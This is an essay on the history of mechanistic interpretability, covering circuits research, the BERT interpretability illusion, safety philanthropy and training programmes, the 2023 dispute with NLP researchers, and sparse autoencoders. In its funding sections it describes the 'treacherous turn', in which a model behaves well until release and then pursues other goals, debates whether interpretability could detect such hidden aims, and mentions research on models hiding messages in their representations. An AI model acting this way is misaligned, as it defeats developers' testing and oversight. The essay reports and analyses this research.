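Olah and colleagues noticed that the car circuit in InceptionV1 has a car neuron in one layer but no separate neuron for cars in the next. There, the model spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, which is possible as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

The smallest example stores two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in a single number:

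*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

A later layer can recover the first feature as max(0, *h*) and the second as max(0, −*h*). Suppose each feature has a value of 1 when present. If only the first is present, *h* = 1 and the layer correctly recovers 1 and 0. If only the second is present, *h* = −1 and the layer correctly recovers 0 and 1. But if both are present, *h* = 0 and the layer recovers 0 for both.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained toy models to squeeze a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct the list. When many features were present at once, the models kept about as many as the layer had room for and ignored the rest. When features were rarely present, the models stored more of them, with occasional errors. This result is about storing features, and *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025)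 reports that little research had yet examined whether networks also learn to calculate with features packed this way.

Superposition is a serious problem for anyone who reads circuits from weights. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called superposition the challenge his group was focused on resolving, and sparse autoencoders soon became the favoured approach.

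### What the format rewarded

The Circuits thread let researchers publish an entire article about one small family of neurons, which Distill called an unusual topic for a machine-learning paper. Previous authors decided which new articles to include, with an uninvolved editor stepping in only if they disagreed. Patient researchers who were good at making diagrams could do well there, and a slightly better benchmark score gave no particular advantage.

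Olah and colleagues wrote that some researchers wanted to judge interpretability by benchmarks and others by user studies, and they deliberately proposed the natural sciences as a third model. A biologist can make a true and testable claim about a cell without first showing that it is useful. But Distill's published criteria did not require authors to compare an explanation with a simpler one, as researchers had done for probes with control tasks since 2019, or to report how many neurons they had examined before choosing the ones in the article. The detailed labelling in *Curve Detectors* covered only one neuron because it took so much manual work.

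Authors sometimes disclosed that they had selected their examples. A caption in *Feature Visualization* states that the directions it shows "were hand-picked for interpretability". Readers can allow for this selection, but they still cannot tell what a typical direction looks like.

### An illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily good examples can mislead. They recorded activations in BERT's last layer for 624,712 sentences from four datasets and, for each neuron, read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

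Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to ones about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that described events and began with a date, and in novels, to sentences about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked like good evidence for a different interpretation of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were random.

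| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences seldom had one. But they changed from dataset to dataset, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that score highest along any direction will often be about the same thing. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the topic of those ten sentences changes with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

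*Curve Detectors* was less vulnerable to this mistake, because its artificial curves and hand-built circuit did not depend on one collection of photographs. But few neurons were studied so thoroughly. For a neuron that detects dog heads, Olah and colleagues thought a feature visualisation and a set of photographs were already "quite a strong argument". If the photographs all come from ImageNet, they are weaker evidence than Olah and colleagues supposed.

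### The case for looking first

Olah and Jermyn, both at Anthropic, later defended this style of research in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argued that researchers in a young science do not yet know what to measure, and that a precise number is worthless if it does not track the property they care about. They admitted that summary statistics had misled them about one of their own methods, which looked promising until they inspected the features it produced.

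They also answer the complaint that their examples are selected. Robert Hooke could have left hundreds of dull specimens out of his seventeenth-century drawings of cells, and the cells would still have been real, because the microscope could not have produced such intricate structure. They think the structure in the weights between curve detectors is also too intricate to be an artifact.

The argument supports the claim that some structure exists, but not a claim about what that structure means. Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must not have another source. Their example is saliency maps, where a striking map may only reproduce the outlines in the photograph. Neuron 221 has a similar problem, because much of the structure in its top sentences came from the dataset. The defence and the BERT experiment are therefore compatible. Looking at examples is a good way to find a hypothesis, but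 testing it requires new data or an intervention.

### Was this a cognitive revolution?

Davies and Khakzar compare the move from saliency maps to mechanistic research with psychology's move away from behaviourism. In the 1950s most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who explained what people do through stimuli and responses. Behaviourism had trouble explaining language learning and working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. In this comparison, a saliency map links a stimulus (the pixels) to a response (the label), while circuits research studies what happens between them.

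The analogy describes the two kinds of explanation well but fits the history less well. *Feature Visualization* traces the idea of optimising a picture to activate a neuron to a 2009 paper, four years before the first saliency maps of AlexNet-style networks. Zeiler and Fergus were studying inner layers in 2013, and language researchers had preferred internal methods all along. Davies and Khakzar themselves consider the two styles complementary.

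Olah started mechanistic research in 2018 with InceptionV1, a classifier of the same kind that others were explaining with saliency maps. Some researchers credit the rise of mechanistic research to the arrival of large general-purpose models, but that does not explain how it began. It may explain the later growth, because many researchers moved to language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

Olah's leadership better explains how circuits research began. He continued the work as he moved from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and after Distill closed. Distill had little independent influence on him because he had co-founded it, but it probably brought his ideas to people who would not otherwise have seen them. His employers mattered more fundamentally because they paid for the thousands of hours his team spent studying individual neurons.

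## 2021–2024: Safety philanthropy, training programmes and a divided field

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had contributed to Distill's prize, offered to fund circuits research outside the companies that employed Olah and his colleagues. It invited proposals of up to $1 million over two years for work on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Applicants could work on measuring risks, better human feedback, truthful models or interpretability.

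Olah wrote the interpretability section of the request for proposals. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the request for the foundation, posted the section online as *Interpretability*. The foundation therefore took its agenda from the person who had started circuits research, but it could still influence other people by giving them a reason to propose the kind of work Olah described.

### The argument from hidden aims

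Olah began by arguing that developers can find the faults they think to test for, and hope to train them away, but other faults may never occur to them. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", a capable model recognises that it is in training, behaves well until its release and then pursues different goals. Its answers in tests before release could be the same as a trustworthy model's, so developers would have to look for the difference inside the model.

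Programmers read each other's code as well as testing it. If researchers could translate a network's weights into algorithms that people understand, auditors could review a model in much the same way.

As evidence that this might work, Olah cited the Circuits thread and an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. The analysis found neurons related to religion, pregnancy and mental health, and one for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Studies of bias usually looked at only a few categories, such as race and gender, so examining the neurons raised concerns that a standard test might have missed. But CLIP was not deceptive, and once someone suspects a bias, they can check for it by testing the model's outputs. The example is therefore stronger evidence for using interpretability to find unexpected faults than for using it to detect deception.

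Olah also described two obstacles, superposition and size. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the model was biased. With superposition, the auditor might instead find that a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, and could conclude much less. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 weights, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model.

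### Grants to universities and to Redwood Research

The conditions favoured the circuits approach. Olah asked for methods that map weights to algorithms, work on widely used networks and could eventually explain a whole model, given enough human effort. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. Methods also had to be able to discover unexpected computations, which an ordinary probe cannot do because a researcher has to choose a concept before training it.

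Applicants also had to explain how success would make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems take control from humanity, and the foundation promised to examine their answers critically. Researchers with purely linguistic questions, such as how networks learn Basque verbs, would have had difficulty meeting this requirement.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14,459,002 for April 2022 across all research directions. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had raised the figure to $15,700,072, without saying how much went to interpretability. The five interpretability researchers on the updated list all worked at universities: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse.

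Open Philanthropy became a regular funder of Bau's work at Northeastern University. It recommended another $562,128 for his research on language models in November 2022 and added $1,095,017 in 2024. It also gave $1,000,000 to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of Harvard, who had helped to expose the interpretability illusion in BERT, to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves.

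The largest sums went to Redwood Research, a new alignment nonprofit. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to it of $9.42 million in 2021, $10.7 million in August 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. These grants were for general support, so only part of the $25.4 million paid for interpretability.

Redwood's best-known circuit, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), concerns sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something away. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, predicts that the recipient is Mary. Roughly, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

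Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a way to test such accounts. Researchers first state which parts of a model matter and what information each one carries. Suppose they think that a head passes on only the identity of the previous token. Its activation should then be interchangeable with its activation in any other text that has the same previous token. They make the swap and see how much worse the model predicts. The result is a score:

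share recovered = (*E*ₛ − *E*ₜ) / (*E*ₛ − *E*₀)

Here *E*₀ is the model's normal prediction error, *E*ₛ is its error when the relevant activations come from unrelated texts, and *E*ₜ is its error when researchers make only the swaps their account permits. If these errors are 3.0, 4.0 and 3.2, the account recovers 80 per cent of the performance. A researcher who has only picked attractive examples will probably score poorly, so the method partly addresses the old complaint about circuits research.

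### Stipends, mentors and ready-made problems

Smaller grants brought people without a laboratory into the field. The Long-Term Future Fund distributes donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) report that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. About 45 per cent of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the two funders were not independent of each other.

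Many grants were stipends for a few months. Joseph Bloom, for example, received $50,000 to look for circuits in a transformer trained to choose actions. The grant's evaluator thought that without it, Bloom would probably seek money elsewhere and then apply for engineering jobs at safety organisations, which were hard to get. A grant like this may have decided whether somebody did interpretability research.

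The fund had less influence on what its grantees studied. In January 2022 it gave Logan Smith $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. That September it gave him the same amount to study how rewards shape a model's values, and in October 2023 to work on sparse autoencoders. Hoagy Cunningham received $20,000 in 2022 to study how models might hide messages in their representations, and $35,923 in 2023 for a paper on sparse coding. The fund helped pay for the field's next big method without choosing it. One of its managers, Oliver Habryka, supported a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner because he thought the work was good, although he disagreed with most of Turner's research directions.

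Newcomers also needed supervisors. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs them with established researchers for about two months, and many continue afterwards on a stipend. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* records $195,000 from Open Philanthropy for the first cohort, in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund added $316,000 in June 2022, when junior researchers had very few other ways to try alignment research. In November 2023 Good Ventures recorded another $2,641,368, bringing Open Philanthropy's total for the programme to about $8.3 million.

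The fifth MATS cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. By summer 2024 the programme had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. By the programme's own count, a fifth of the final projects in the summer 2023 cohort involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless call MATS a key point of entry for interpretability researchers from outside machine learning.

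People who arrived this way could choose problems that others had already written down. Olah recommended that beginners describe a new feature or circuit, because they could reliably find one and would learn a useful check on other methods. Neel Nanda published a beginner's guide and a list of *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's next report that Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to spend six months moving into the field, and that one of his goals was to solve a problem from Nanda's list.

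The fund also gave $61,460 for a training programme in Manila and $50,000 to Bryce Meyer for open-source tools. Longterm Wiki, which copies grant databases, lists a further $90,000 for Meyer to maintain TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and changing a model's activations. A newcomer could begin within weeks using this library, a small public model and a problem from the list, while researchers in other parts of alignment had to spend much longer defining the problem.

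### Segerie's critique

By 2023 people inside the safety movement were questioning the argument behind the grants. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through twenty reasons Nanda had collected for thinking the research would make AI safer, and disagreed with most of them.

Segerie mainly criticised the claim that interpretability could detect deception. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had ranked interpretability methods on eight levels and thought that only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie judged that the field had reached the second level. Redwood's test of an account of induction heads showed how much work remained. In a model with only two layers, the account recovered 86 per cent of the performance after the researchers had refined it four times.

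Hubinger had pointed out that a model could be disposed to seize power without ever having planned to, because no opportunity had come up. A factory cleaning robot likewise has no plan for operating in a jungle. An auditor who searched a model's activations for a deceptive plan might also find none, then, because the model had never formed one.

Segerie was most confident in criticising "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or may just recognise guns. The abilities people fear, such as hacking, combine many harmless parts. Researchers had already labelled neurons in vision models automatically, but Segerie thought this had not changed how anyone made those models safer.

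This objection is strong against a bare list of features but weaker against the audit Olah had in mind, which also traces what each feature does, as in the nurse and doctor example. Segerie replied that listing circuits would have the same problem. That seems too hasty, because a circuit that leads from a gun to a label differs from one that leads from a gun to an order. But Hubinger's point applies to both kinds of list, and nobody had an answer to it.

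Segerie also thought that other methods would usually work better than interpretability. If a company announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, it would probably have detected the deception with ordinary prompts. Researchers could also study deception by training small models to deceive. Segerie suspected that Redwood had given up interpretability for this reason. If interpretability research did succeed, it might help companies build more capable models, which could make matters worse.

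One commenter defended interpretability by arguing that research effort cannot simply be moved from one problem to another. The commenter said that interpretability gives quick feedback and suits people with a machine learning background, who might do poor work on conceptual problems they found frustrating. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already made a modest case for interpretability in a comment on Bergal and Beckstead's post. He was excited about work on small parts of models, even if it did not scale, because it might produce convincing warnings about future risks or help in unpredictable ways.

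A sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that current work explained too little of what models do to be useful, but that it was hard to be confident a new field would fail. Segerie, who admitted overstating some claims, still called the research commendable and thought its best use so far was outreach.

The replies defend interpretability as a long-term bet and a good way to train researchers, but they don't show that it could detect a hidden aim in a model, which was the main reason for funding it.

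### A second community of language researchers

The circuits approach had been new in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that when its researchers turned to language, they continued what NLP researchers were already doing with probes, neurons and attention heads. But most of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, and many wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

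They also shared their work in different places. Until mid-2023 most of it appeared on blogs and two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers discussed it on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. The newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums as a lack of interest.

Some members of the wider alignment community opposed publishing interpretability research, because a better understanding of models might help people build dangerous ones. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the question in a 2023 post. Others wanted more contact with academics. The Long-Term Future Fund weighed both views when a team asked for $40,000 to turn forum posts on steering vectors into conference papers. Its managers worried that better steering could make models more profitable and so speed up AI development.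 They funded the project anyway, hoping that academic criticism would make the work more rigorous and draw other researchers to alignment.

A conference rule also helped keep the groups apart. Until 2024, ACL barred authors from posting preprints in the weeks before submission and during review, which was awkward for people used to posting results immediately. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the rule discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to NLP venues.

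### The quarrel of 2023

When the newcomers began publishing in academic venues, NLP researchers complained that they were presenting old results as new. Yonatan Belinkov of BlackboxNLP wrote that one paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years or so. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said that a finding about language models reminded him of a paper from 2014.

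The complaint is easy to check in at least one case. Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model, to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models. Two groups, one led by Atticus Geiger, had already used the technique in 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper it credited as non-mechanistic.

The teaching materials made such mistakes likely. Reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who worked through them carefully could still have missed the first control tasks for probes and the dispute over attention, which came earlier.

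But some of the complaints were about work other than circuits research. Belinkov's was about a paper on "representation engineering", which studies patterns across many neurons and was presented as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. His criticism of the paper's reading may have been fair, but it is weak evidence about researchers who were looking for circuits.

Mechanistic researchers had their own account of what was new. Olah wanted to find algorithms without deciding in advance what to look for, whereas NLP researchers had mostly started from a concept such as number or part of speech. Induction heads illustrate the difference. Others had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that explaining how two heads work together went further. Nanda put less weight on methods, writing that the field "feels distinct" because of its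 culture and its taste in research problems.

### Four meanings of one word

By 2024 many researchers no longer knew what "mechanistic interpretability" meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research on a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
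- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

These meanings can classify the same study differently. Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 study of singular and plural subjects fits both technical meanings because they intervened on the model's activations, but it does not fit the narrow cultural one because they were NLP researchers. If an NLP researcher trains a simple probe without intervening on the model, the work fits only the two broad meanings.

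Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Even the usual account of induction heads would not meet this definition, because that account leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

### Did money spread the label?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" because of the money and excitement around it. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they write. They cite the millions that effective altruist charities had given, and a professor's remark that incoming PhD students are most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

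Saphra and Wiegreffe both came from NLP, and Wiegreffe had taken part in the dispute over attention, so they were not neutral observers. Their evidence for the quarrel is mostly social-media posts, which show that some academics were annoyed but not how many. They also sorted researchers into communities partly by the researchers' social ties, which may make the division look cleaner than it was. But they discussed their account of the history with Nanda and Olah, and they credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular.

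The grant records only partly support the claim about money. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a $116,072 grant in September 2023 for a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory. But Bau's much larger grants of 2022 and 2024 were for "interpreting large language models", and Wattenberg and Viégas also received a grant without "mechanistic" in its title, listed in Longterm Wiki as *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy funded more than one camp. It funded Artzi in 2022 for work on human feedback, and later gave Geiger's group $737,000 for research, mentoring and course materials on mechanistic interpretability.

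Funders became more selective while the label spread. By spring 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability projects because it thought others now funded and hired enough people in the area. An academic who adopted the label in 2024 to win a stipend from the fund would therefore have faced a higher standard than earlier applicants. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, MATS also planned to have fewer mentors in the subject.

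Popularity with students is a more plausible cause, because a professor who wants good doctoral applicants has reason to use the word they search for, however the laboratory is funded. Researchers may also have adopted the label simply because it was accurate, since much NLP work had always fitted the broad technical meaning and that meaning had become common. Separating these explanations would require comparing when funded and unfunded researchers began to use the word, which Saphra and Wiegreffe did not attempt.

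Philanthropic money probably mattered more at an earlier stage. It paid for mentors, stipends and tools that helped people enter the field without a PhD place, and those people made up much of the audience academics later wanted to reach.

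## 2023–2024: Sparse autoencoders become the common project

In the autumn of 2023, within about a month of each other, two groups published work using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. SAEs rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. The groups were Olah's team at Anthropic and a loose team of five, three of whom had support from the AI safety movement's grants and training programmes. Within a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also trained SAEs, and the method was among the most popular topics in mechanistic interpretability.

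### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be the list of activations that a layer computes for one token. Researchers choose a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons, sometimes hundreds of times more. Each entry is a direction *d*, a list of the same length as *x*. The SAE then works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a coefficient for every entry, *c* = max(0, *Mx* + *b*), where *M* and *b* are the encoder's weights and offsets. Most coefficients should be zero.
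2. The decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results. The sum is a reconstruction of the activations, *x̂* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose λ to set how much it counts. They don't specify features in advance. After training, they look at the texts that activate an entry and try to work out what it means.

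Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first entry plus 1.6 times the second, and also 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.56 for using the first two entries and 0.40 for using only the third, so training favours the single entry.

The example also shows why training makes coefficients systematically too small, a flaw researchers call shrinkage. If the coefficient of the third entry falls from 2 to 1.9, the squared error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.38, for a lower total of 0.39. Many later designs tried to prevent shrinkage.

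### Two scores and the missing 5 per cent

Researchers usually describe an SAE by two numbers. One is the average number of active entries per token, which should be low so that a person has little to read. The other is the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovers. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Researchers measure it in normal use, then with the layer's activations set to zero, and then with the SAE's reconstruction in their place:

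loss recovered = (*L* removed − *L* SAE) / (*L* removed − *L* normal)

If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 10.0 without the layer and is 3.35 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 6.65 of the 7.0 increase, or 95 per cent.

Because the score is an average, nobody could tell from the missing 5 per cent whether the SAE made every prediction very slightly worse, or did well on ordinary text and failed on the few passages where the model does something dangerous. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) warned that the remainder probably consisted of a long tail of features, so that each further gain would need more and more entries.

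The percentage also depends on how much removing the layer raises the loss. If the loss without the layer were 6.5 instead of 10.0, the same SAE would recover only 90 per cent. The problem is worst for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Setting it to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reported that their SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The researchers thought the second measure was more natural, and it makes the result look much less complete.

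### Sparse coding before 2023

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drew on older mathematics. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for images from the images themselves, and the method became influential in image processing. In NLP, Trifonov and colleagues published sparse, interpretable representations of sentences in 2018. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues call that work a precedent for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies. Zeyu Yun applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021 with colleagues including Olshausen and Yann LeCun. LeCun had argued in the 2017 debate that testing matters more than explanation.

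Researchers looking for circuits did not widely take up any of this work. In 2022, Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" gave them a reason to expect a large dictionary to help. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an early report on SAEs to the Alignment Forum, and it led directly to the first of the two 2023 papers.

### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. There were thousands of entries, too many for people to read, so the paper used an automated method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read some texts that activated an entry and described what they had in common. A second model used the description to predict the entry's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation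 between the predicted and real activations.

Among the first five entries in one dictionary, "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. On average, the entries scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the researchers also needed to edit fewer entries to change the model's answer than they did with one of the older methods.

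The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the researchers inserted one into the smaller model, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40. They still hoped the technique would be a step towards enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features, which Segerie criticised the same year.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition by letting very few neurons be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and has to tell apart four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects one context, the model splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects either of two contexts, the model always splits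 its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings.

The team turned to dictionaries for models that were already trained. It preferred SAEs to older algorithms partly because SAEs could handle billions of examples. It also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself could not access.

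"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary it examined most had 4,096 entries, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated this entry and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly. When the researchers switched the entry off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

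They had chosen this entry because it was easy to check, but they also tested a wider sample. An annotator scored how well an interpretation fitted each entry or neuron. The median score was 12 for ranges of an entry's activation and 0 for neurons, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. This is better evidence than the hand-picked examples common in earlier circuits research.

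The dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and one with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5 per cent. Larger dictionaries added missing features and also split existing ones. A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while one with 4,096 entries had three and one with 16,384 had many more. This splitting makes it hard to say when a dictionary is complete.

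Anthropic published its paper on its own Transformer Circuits site, with an interactive page for every feature. The five researchers outside Anthropic submitted theirs for peer review, and the ICLR conference published it in 2024 with Huben and Cunningham as the first two authors.

### Millions of features and a bridge

A one-layer model is a very weak language model, so it was reasonable to doubt that the method would work on a useful one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported SAEs for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The largest SAE had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

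Some features were abstract. One responded to many kinds of programming error, including a misspelled variable and a division by zero, but not to misspelled English. Forcing this feature on made the model report an error in correct code. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million, which the team thought might still be orders of magnitude short of a full set. Finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing than was used to train Claude.

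Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features related to deception, scam emails and biological weapons. They cautioned against reading too much into them, since a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar, and wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

Two days after the paper, according to *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic released a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. It was online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" after it offered "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that it wanted to let people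 see the effect that interpretability research can have.

The demonstration is good evidence that the direction influences what Claude writes, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use, because in the paper's version of the experiment the team set the feature to ten times its highest observed value. Researchers could already steer models with directions found without an SAE. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches in a few cases, building each alternative direction from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature. The alternatives mostly failed, but the team left open whether the SAE's advantage would matter in practice, where a researcher could collect more examples.

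OpenAI's paper followed in June. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of the entries were dead. In some tests without their measures to prevent dead entries, up to 90 per cent died. They acknowledged that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

### Free dictionaries and a public website

Outsiders could not repeat either company's main experiment, because the weights of Claude and GPT-4 were private. Anthropic did not disclose the size of its model and left the units off some graphs. OpenAI released its code, dictionaries for the much older GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the features of both GPT-4 and GPT-2 small.

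In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for every layer of two open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and for some layers of a third with 27 billion. They explained that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. A doctoral student could now download SAEs for a fairly capable model and start work. They presented the release at BlackboxNLP, the workshop of the academic community that had complained about mechanistic researchers a year earlier. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. It covers models from 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

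People without programming experience could browse features on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in summer 2023. At first it collected explanations of GPT-2's neurons from the public, using data and code from OpenAI. Then Joseph Bloom, who was at MATS, supplied SAEs for the same model, and Lin turned them into about 295,000 pages, one for each feature. In March 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) said that the site would now concentrate on SAEs. To have their own dictionaries hosted, researchers could apply with a form that took less than five minutes.

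The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the site's first year in this new role. The fund had earlier given Bloom a grant for circuits research, and he moved to SAEs afterwards. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, also offers SAELens, free software for SAE research. By 2026 visitors to Neuronpedia could search more than 50 million features and other directions.

### A competition over two numbers

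The obvious way for researchers to show that a new SAE design was an improvement was to compare its trade-off between sparsity and error with that of an older design. Allowing more active entries makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to read. Researchers train several SAEs of each design with different sparsity settings and plot the number of active entries against the error. By this standard, the new design is better if its curve lies below the old one. The test needs no human judges.

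Most of the new designs changed how the encoder decides which entries are active:

| Design | What it changes | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Chooses the active entries separately from their coefficients | Less shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry and sets smaller values to zero | Better reconstruction for the same number of active entries |
| TopK | Keeps the *k* largest coefficients and drops the sparsity penalty | No shrinkage, and direct control of sparsity |
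| BatchTopK | Shares out the budget of active entries across many tokens | Better reconstruction than TopK |

Other researchers changed what SAEs are trained to do. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, so it describes a computation and not just a set of activations. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several models and can show which features the models share. Dan Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations.

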